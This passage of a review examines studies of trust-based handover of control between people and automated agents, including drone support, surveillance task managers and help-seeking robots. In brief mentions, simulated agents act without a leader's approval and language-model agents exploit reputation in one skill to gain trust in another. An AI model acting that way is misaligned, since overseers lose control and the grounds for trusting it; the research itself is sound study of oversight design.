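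Centeio Jorge and colleagues compared signs of a person's trustworthiness with their performance in a simulated supermarket, where 54 people collected products, some of them at the request of artificial agents. Several correlations were high. Moves per second correlated at 0.7 with the number of tasks completed for one agent, and time per task correlated at −0.7. But the signs and the performance were measured in the same ten-minute session. Someone who finishes each task faster will finish more of them in that time, so these correlations do not show that early behaviour predicts later success.

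The less automatic relationships were also weaker. Honesty correlated at 0.3 with the share of requested tasks that a person completed, and the 95% interval included zero. Keeping commitments had zero correlation with both measures of success. Commitment may still matter, because hardly anyone gave up on a task, and a score that is perfect for almost everyone cannot separate reliable people from unreliable ones.

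In simulated search and rescue, Marossi measured only people's reactions to an agent's trust scores, and Ali and colleagues tested their ability estimates only on a simulated human.

Driving research has a similar gap. Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, propose that an automated truck rate the driver of the truck ahead on consistency, obedience to traffic rules and adaptation to conditions, and follow more closely when the rating is higher. In their simulations, feedback can make trust between driver and truck grow or collapse, but these patterns follow from the model's equations. Testing whether the ratings predict performance would require data from real drivers, such as whether those with low ratings later brake more abruptly.

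Studies of language-model agents often compare machines with each other. The negotiation experiments that identified a saboteur had no human participants, and *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) asks whether an AI agent should have one trust score or a separate score for each skill. Sharing evidence between skills improved accuracy up to a point. Beyond that, it mainly gave agents more opportunity to exploit a good reputation in one skill to gain trust in another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes reputation systems that cover both people and AI agents, which would at least produce the records needed to test trust values for both.

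In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 scenarios that required them to decide when to rely on a simulated partner, check its work or help it. The partners' chances of success followed stated rules, so the researchers could calculate the best decision exactly. The models made that decision between 80.9% and 99.0% of the time.

This tests how models use evidence, since the researchers wrote the rules that determine the partners' performance, but it does show why accurate prediction is not enough. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities in some scenarios, some mistakes disappeared but new ones appeared. Models also paid for 108 unnecessary checks on partners, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free. A supervisor can similarly waste effort by collecting evidence to refine a trust value when no plausible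 result would change who should be in control.

### Failures too rare to count

The tests above involve parties that fail often, so predictions about them are easy to check. Supervisors of aircraft or weapons care most about failures that may never appear in the record. If an agent has a constant failure rate q and its trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence.

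| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

After 300 successes in a row, the Beta mean is 301/302, or about 0.997. If one failure does as much harm as 1,000 successes do good, the agent is worth using only if it fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. The record is also compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 100, so it can't show whether the agent is worth using.

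Forgetting makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.98, the Beta rule never holds more than 50 trials' worth of evidence, so even a perfect record cannot raise the trust value above 51/52, or 0.981. The program will predict a failure rate of at least 1.9% whether the agent fails once in 100 trials or once in a million. A hard window can instead set trust too high. If an agent fails once in 1,000 trials, a window of 100 will contain no failures about 90% of the time, and the share correct will usually be 1 just before the next failure.

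Comparing two reliable parties is even harder. If an operator fails once in 1,000 trials and an agent once in 500, a supervisor would need about 23,500 trials from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

When failures are rare, the Brier score barely distinguishes accurate predictions from overconfident ones. If an agent fails once in 1,000 trials, always predicting success with certainty gives an expected score of 0.001000, while predicting the correct 99.9% chance of success gives 0.000999. A logarithmic score separates the two clearly. It is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so a single failure after a prediction of certain success results in an infinite penalty.

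Near misses can provide more evidence than failures because they happen more often. Suppose one near miss in 50 turns into a failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials would then have a near miss about once in 20 trials, or 15 times in 300. That is enough to notice a large change, but the estimated failure rate depends on the one-in-50 ratio, which may come from older equipment or different conditions. Tests made difficult on purpose have a similar weakness. An agent that fails often in simulated fog is probably a poor choice for real fog, but we can't tell from its simulated failure rate how often it will fail on a clear day.

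## Does allocating control by trust improve results?

A supervisor can predict performance well and still not help the team, because it affects the result only when its choice differs from the operator's. In the 2007 replay of the guessing game, the trust model would have gained about four correct answers per 100 trials over the students' own choices, but the students never saw what it chose. A gain that small could easily disappear if people tried less hard after a program overruled them, or if they needed a few moments after each handover to understand the situation.

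As Dekker and Woods's objection implies, handing over control can also change the performance that the trust values are supposed to predict. *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, a paper on software that moves tasks between team members, asks whether someone doing badly would improve with one fewer task, and whether someone doing well could take on more. Neither question can be answered from past outcomes alone. Suppose an operator handling four tasks gets 60% right on each, while an automated agent would get 65%. A supervisor that goes by the higher trust value will give the agent all four tasks, and the team will score 65%. If the operator could get 80% right with only two tasks, an even split would score 72.5%. The supervisor could not learn this from the record, because the operator has always had four tasks.

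### The drone support experiment

In *Effects of Reliance Support on Team Performance by Advising and Adaptive Autonomy*, van Maanen, Wisse and colleagues tested trust-based support on people while they worked. Eighteen people, working in pairs, did the drone task with no support, with advice, and with a program that could take over their choices, in an order that varied between pairs. Everyone also did an extra session without support, which the researchers used to fit the trust models to each person.

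Both kinds of support compared the belief model's estimate, here from the relative trust model, with the performance model's estimate for each source of answers: the participant, the colleague and the classifier.

In the advice condition, an arrow appeared beside a source when the two estimates differed by more than 0.08. The researchers chose this threshold, the average difference in a pilot study, to make sure that arrows would appear, so it was not a level at which advice was known to help. The paper also describes the arrows inconsistently. An upward arrow is supposed to mean "rely on this source more", but under the printed rule it appears when the participant already trusts the source too much, so the advice was backwards if the program followed that rule.

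In the takeover condition, the program added up the sizes of the differences for all three sources, regardless of their direction. The total determined the level of autonomy.

| Total difference | Level | Who chose which answer to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | Manual | The participant |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | Management by execution | The participant, but only after pressing a key to confirm; otherwise the program |
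| Above 0.25 | Autonomous | The program |

When the program chose, it followed the source with the highest performance estimate. The takeover limits were low. If each of the three sources had the pilot's average difference of 0.08, the total would be 0.24, just below the limit for a full takeover.

The total could also be large when the participant was about to make a good choice. Suppose a participant's estimated trust is 0.95 in the classifier and 0.60 in themselves, while the performance model gives 0.70 and 0.55, and both models give the colleague the same, much lower value. The differences add up to 0.30, so the program takes over. It then follows the classifier, as the participant would probably have done anyway, so the team gains nothing from the takeover.

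The team's score was one minus the average penalty per area. The team received a full penalty for attacking an area that needed help, helping an area that should have been attacked, or making no decision. It received half a penalty for smaller mistakes, such as attacking an area best left alone.

| Support | Average score | Standard deviation | Median satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.068 | not rated |
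| Arrows | 0.894 | 0.045 | 3 |
| Takeover | 0.870 | 0.053 | 2 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Scores were 0.022 higher with the arrows than with no support, which is about two penalty points over 98 areas, or roughly four fewer of the smaller mistakes. Scores were very slightly lower with takeover than with no support, so the paper's description of performance as somewhat higher with support is true only of the arrows. People were also significantly less satisfied with takeover than with the arrows (p = 0.02).

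### What so small a sample can detect

Eighteen people took part, but the published test statistic implies that the main analysis covered only 13. It also implies a standard error of about 0.013 for the difference between two kinds of support. That gives 95% intervals of about −0.006 to 0.050 for the effect of the arrows and −0.030 to 0.025 for the effect of takeover.

With 13 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.041. The average penalty without support was 0.128, so to have an effect that size, support would have had to eliminate almost a third of all penalties. Detecting an effect the size of the arrows' observed advantage would take about 40 people. These figures are optimistic because they treat the participants as independent, although each person saw a partner's answers. The experiment therefore shows only that support didn't have a very large effect,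 not that it is useless.

Van Maanen and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained more, but the way improvement was calculated could produce this pattern by itself. The correlation between a person's score without support and their improvement was −0.76 for the arrows and −0.74 for takeover, both highly significant. Improvement was the supported score minus the unsupported score, so someone who happened to do badly without support would look like a weak performer and also tend to show a larger gain, whatever the program did. Given the published standard deviations, the correlations would have been −0.83 and −0.79 even if people's scores with and without support had been unrelated.

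Support may still have helped weaker performers, but these correlations are not good evidence that it did. A better test would measure competence in a separate session, such as the extra one that every participant had done without support.

The researchers expected support to help more in the hard half of the task, but found no significant difference between the halves (p = 0.52). They suggest that the arrows may have distracted people from the video, and that people who disliked the takeovers may have put in less effort. A simpler explanation for the takeover result is that the program's choices of whom to rely on were not significantly better than the participants' own, so using them instead did not improve results.

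### The Air Force laboratory's autonomous manager

Gains are larger in simulations, which involve no real people who might resent being overruled. *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* (Frame, Boydstun and Lopez, 2019) describes the Autonomous Manager, a program developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It divides four surveillance tasks, such as watching separate video feeds, between an analyst and a machine.

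The manager first compares the team's average performance with a minimum set by the user. If performance is too low, it moves the task that is going worst from the analyst to the machine, or vice versa. If performance is acceptable, it checks the analyst's workload, which it estimates from heart rate. The machine takes over the analyst's worst task when workload is too high, and the analyst gets the machine's worst task when workload is too low. The manager also returns to the previous division of work if that did substantially better, partly to prevent rapid switching.

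*Developing an Autonomous Task Manager for Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Human-Machine Teams* (Lopez, Frame and Boydstun, 2018) reports 10,000 simulated runs in which the analyst working alone scored 50.0% on average and the managed team 61.3%. (The report prints 66.3% for the team, but its stated gain of 11.37 points implies the lower figure.) Giving every task to the better party would have scored 66.8%, so the manager achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain. When abilities changed abruptly six times at random points during a run, the gain was still 10.3 points.

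Much of this gain reflects how the simulation chose the analyst's and the machine's abilities. The scores without a manager are consistent with abilities drawn at random between 0 and 100%, which would put the two an average of 33 points apart on each task. With gaps that large, even a crude rule can identify many tasks assigned to the weaker party. When both were experts in a later simulation, with abilities averaging 85%, the manager's benefit was negligible. When only the analyst was an expert, the managed team did slightly worse than the analyst alone.

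The simulation also provides little evidence about the value of physiological signals. Heart rate rose with the number of tasks, but the simulation sampled performance separately, so relieving an overworked analyst could not improve the analyst's work. Frame and colleagues cite better evidence from a 2003 experiment by Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues, in which people performed better when automation responded to their own physiological signals than when it followed the same pattern of changes regardless of those signals. Both groups had the same amount of automation, so only the timing could explain the difference.

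*Development of an Autonomous Manager for Dyadic Human-Machine Teams* (Frame, Boydstun and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test of the manager with people. Participants did four image-identification tasks at once with a simulated machine partner, and the manager moved tasks when team performance fell below a limit. The 11-point gain comes from the earlier simulation, not this test.

A manager that models workers in more detail does not always allocate tasks better. In *Using cognitive agents to design dynamic task allocation systems*, Fisher, Frame and Stevens simulated pairs of workers sharing four parts of a surveillance task. Some workers had constant abilities, some had abilities that changed at random, some got worse as their workload rose, and some did best with a moderate workload. Managers that assumed a particular effect of workload did best when the assumption was right, but did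 poorly with workers whose abilities were constant or random. A manager that used only each worker's average performance over the whole record did moderately well with most kinds of worker.

None of the managers did much better than random allocation when workers tired under load and recovered with rest. Each allocation then affects how well the worker will do next, which a plain average cannot represent. Fisher and colleagues did not test a manager that modeled fatigue, because they could not estimate the model's parameters reliably with their software. So their result doesn't show that such a manager would fail.

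### Managers that learn when to delegate

The manager can also learn from experience which party to choose in each situation. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) tested this on a 10 by 15 grid. Two simulated agents had to find a path to a goal, and the manager chose which one made each move. One agent stood in for the human, using a learning method modelled on human memory. Each agent tended to make mistakes on certain squares.

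The manager's only information was the team's position, which agent it had chosen and the result of the whole game. From this it learned to avoid choosing an agent on the squares where that agent made mistakes. Error-prone agents did up to about 80% better as a managed team than alone, and the trained manager did up to 38% better than one that chose at random.

These figures are the best cases, and the 80% may not improve on the better of the two agents. The manager also trained for 20,000 games, far more than any person could play, and switching between agents carried no penalty. The simulation shows that a manager can learn where each agent is weak if the weaknesses stay in the same places, but a human operator's lapses may not follow such a pattern.

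Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, addressed the frequent switching. In a driving simulation, whoever had control kept it until the car broke a limit, for instance by going too fast or getting too close to another vehicle. The manager then chose again and could leave the same driver in control. Its training rewarded good driving and penalised situations that required it to step in. In some cases, the team performed about 87% better than the better driver did alone. When one driver was much better than the other, the manager mostly learned to rely on that driver. The human driver was again simulated, so the study does not test whether a person could take over safely just after the car had broken a limit.

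### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also use an estimate of trust to decide when to offer control to a person. The tunnel-exploring robot studied by Jiang and colleagues asked for help when it predicted that it would make slow progress alone. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) designed a robot that asks for help when it predicts that the person will interrupt.

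In one experiment, people watched a simulated robot collect objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tried alone or asked the person to operate its arm. If it tried alone, the person could step in. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when its path was clear and 75% when something was in the way. The team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help, 0 if the person stepped in, and −4 if it failed.

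If p is the chance that the person lets the robot go ahead, trying alone to get an obstructed object is worth

p × (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4) = 1.25p

Asking is worth 1 point, so the robot should try alone only if p is above 0.8. Data from 33 people gave an estimate for p of 0.94 when trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. The robot does not observe trust directly, but works out the probability b that trust is high from what has happened so far. It should therefore try alone if

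0.94b + 0.43(1 − b) > 0.8

which means that b must exceed about 0.73. The researchers' planning program arrived at the same threshold, although it also considered how each action would affect future trust. Building trust for later seems to have had almost no influence on the decision.

Eighteen other people then worked with two versions of the robot, one that used this rule and one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the rule and 69 without it (p = 0.0007). People also reported more trust in the robot that asked for help (p = 0.03). These results are much stronger evidence from human participants than those of the drone experiment.

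However, the scoring favors the robot that asks. When a person operates the arm, the team gets 1 point if the robot asked and 0 if the person interrupted, even if the person collects the same object in the same way. A request may well be less disruptive than an interruption, but part of the gain comes from awarding a point for that difference.

The experiment also did not include a robot that always asked for help with obstructed objects. At the expected success rates, such a robot would have scored about 76, roughly halfway between the two versions, without estimating trust. Luck probably also contributed to the trust-based version's score of 84, since a robot that tried every object alone and was never interrupted would have an expected score of only about 81.

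*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) gave the supervisor a second task, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. The robot also estimated the supervisor's engagement in this task. When engagement was low, the robot asked for help with obstructed objects, because people who neglected the ball were probably watching the robot closely and about to interrupt. When engagement was high, it asked only if trust was low.

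The researchers fitted the model to 11 people and tested it on five others. The median score was 65.75 with the new robot, compared with 57 with a robot that never asked, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Most of the five did better with the new robot. Even if all five had, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in 16, so this is only a promising pilot.

### Who should have the last word?

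Automatic reallocation is easiest to justify when time is short, as it is for van Maanen's naval officer. Frame and colleagues argue that no human manager could combine performance figures, heart rate and eye movements fast enough to allocate tasks in real time.

In experiments on manufacturing teams, Shah and co-authors found that a robot could allocate tasks better than a human worker, and that people preferred to let the robot do it (p < 0.001 for both). This seems to conflict with the low satisfaction in the drone experiment. The results probably differ because allocating tasks leaves people free to do their own part, whereas the drone program took away a judgement that participants were in the middle of making.

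A veto improves accuracy only if the operator can tell the supervisor's wrong choices from its right ones. Suppose the two disagree 100 times, exactly one is right each time, and the supervisor is right 66 times. An operator who blocks half of the supervisor's 34 wrong choices prevents 17 mistakes, so the veto helps only if the operator blocks fewer than 17 of the 66 right choices. If the supervisor is right 95 times, blocking half of its wrong choices prevents only two or three mistakes, and blocking just three right choices can outweigh that benefit.

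Even then, unequal harms can justify a veto. If a mistaken attack does ten times as much harm as missing a justified one, stopping one mistaken attack is worth blocking up to ten justified ones. This supports a one-way veto, in which the operator can stop an attack the program has chosen but the program can't order one the operator has refused.

The default when the operator doesn't respond also matters. At the middle level of the drone experiment, the program's choice stood unless the participant confirmed their own in time. This suits a task where any delay is harmful. When the program may be about to attack, it is safer to leave the area alone until someone confirms the attack.

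#### Responsibility

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue for human control on grounds of responsibility. If a robot watching a building finds a civilian who needs help escaping, they argue, a human should decide whether it continues the mission or helps, because the choice is a question of values. They propose that teams decide before a mission when a robot must hand back control. A slow rover mapping an empty building could work alone, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians would need closer human control.

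Under this proposal, the trust required depends on the situation. A robot with a trust value of 0.95 and an operator with 0.80 might both be trusted to search an empty room. In a morally difficult case, the operator could keep control despite the lower value, because a record of successful searches doesn't show that the robot should decide whose safety comes first. An operator who has two seconds to approve a decision may be only formally responsible for it, so operators need enough time and information to decide. Webb and Hunt offer a framework but do not test whether it improves performance.

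#### Skill loss

An operator who rarely has control gets little practice. If their performance declines, their trust value will fall the next time they do the task, and a supervisor that gives control to whoever has the higher value will give them even less. The lower value may be accurate, but the supervisor helped to cause the decline. A veto doesn't solve this problem, because someone who only approves a machine's work may lose the skill needed to recognise its mistakes.

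Regular practice is a better remedy, and moving control back and forth can provide that practice. Frame and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which people detected automation failures better when task allocation adapted during the work. The occasional low-stakes turns that keep an idle operator's trust value up to date could therefore also help preserve skill.

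#### Wrong takeovers

Giving people more authority after an unwanted takeover may not restore their trust. In the master's thesis *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), 30 people led a simulated search-and-rescue team with two artificial agents. About a third of the way through, the agents acted without the leader's approval. Afterwards, all participants received a promise to do better. For one group, an agent also lowered its own level of automation and let the leader restrict its cooperation with the other agent.

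Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 15 people in each, the study could reliably detect only a difference of around one standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The study also tested a change of authority after the damage had occurred. A veto that prevents the unwanted action could work better.

### Use outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a system in everyday use that gives control to whichever party has the higher trust value. The drone program, the Autonomous Manager and the robots that asked for help all worked in simulated environments, even when they worked with real people. Frame and colleagues used an analyst doing all four tasks alone as their baseline because surveillance teams worked that way in 2019, when the automation meant to share those tasks was still under development.
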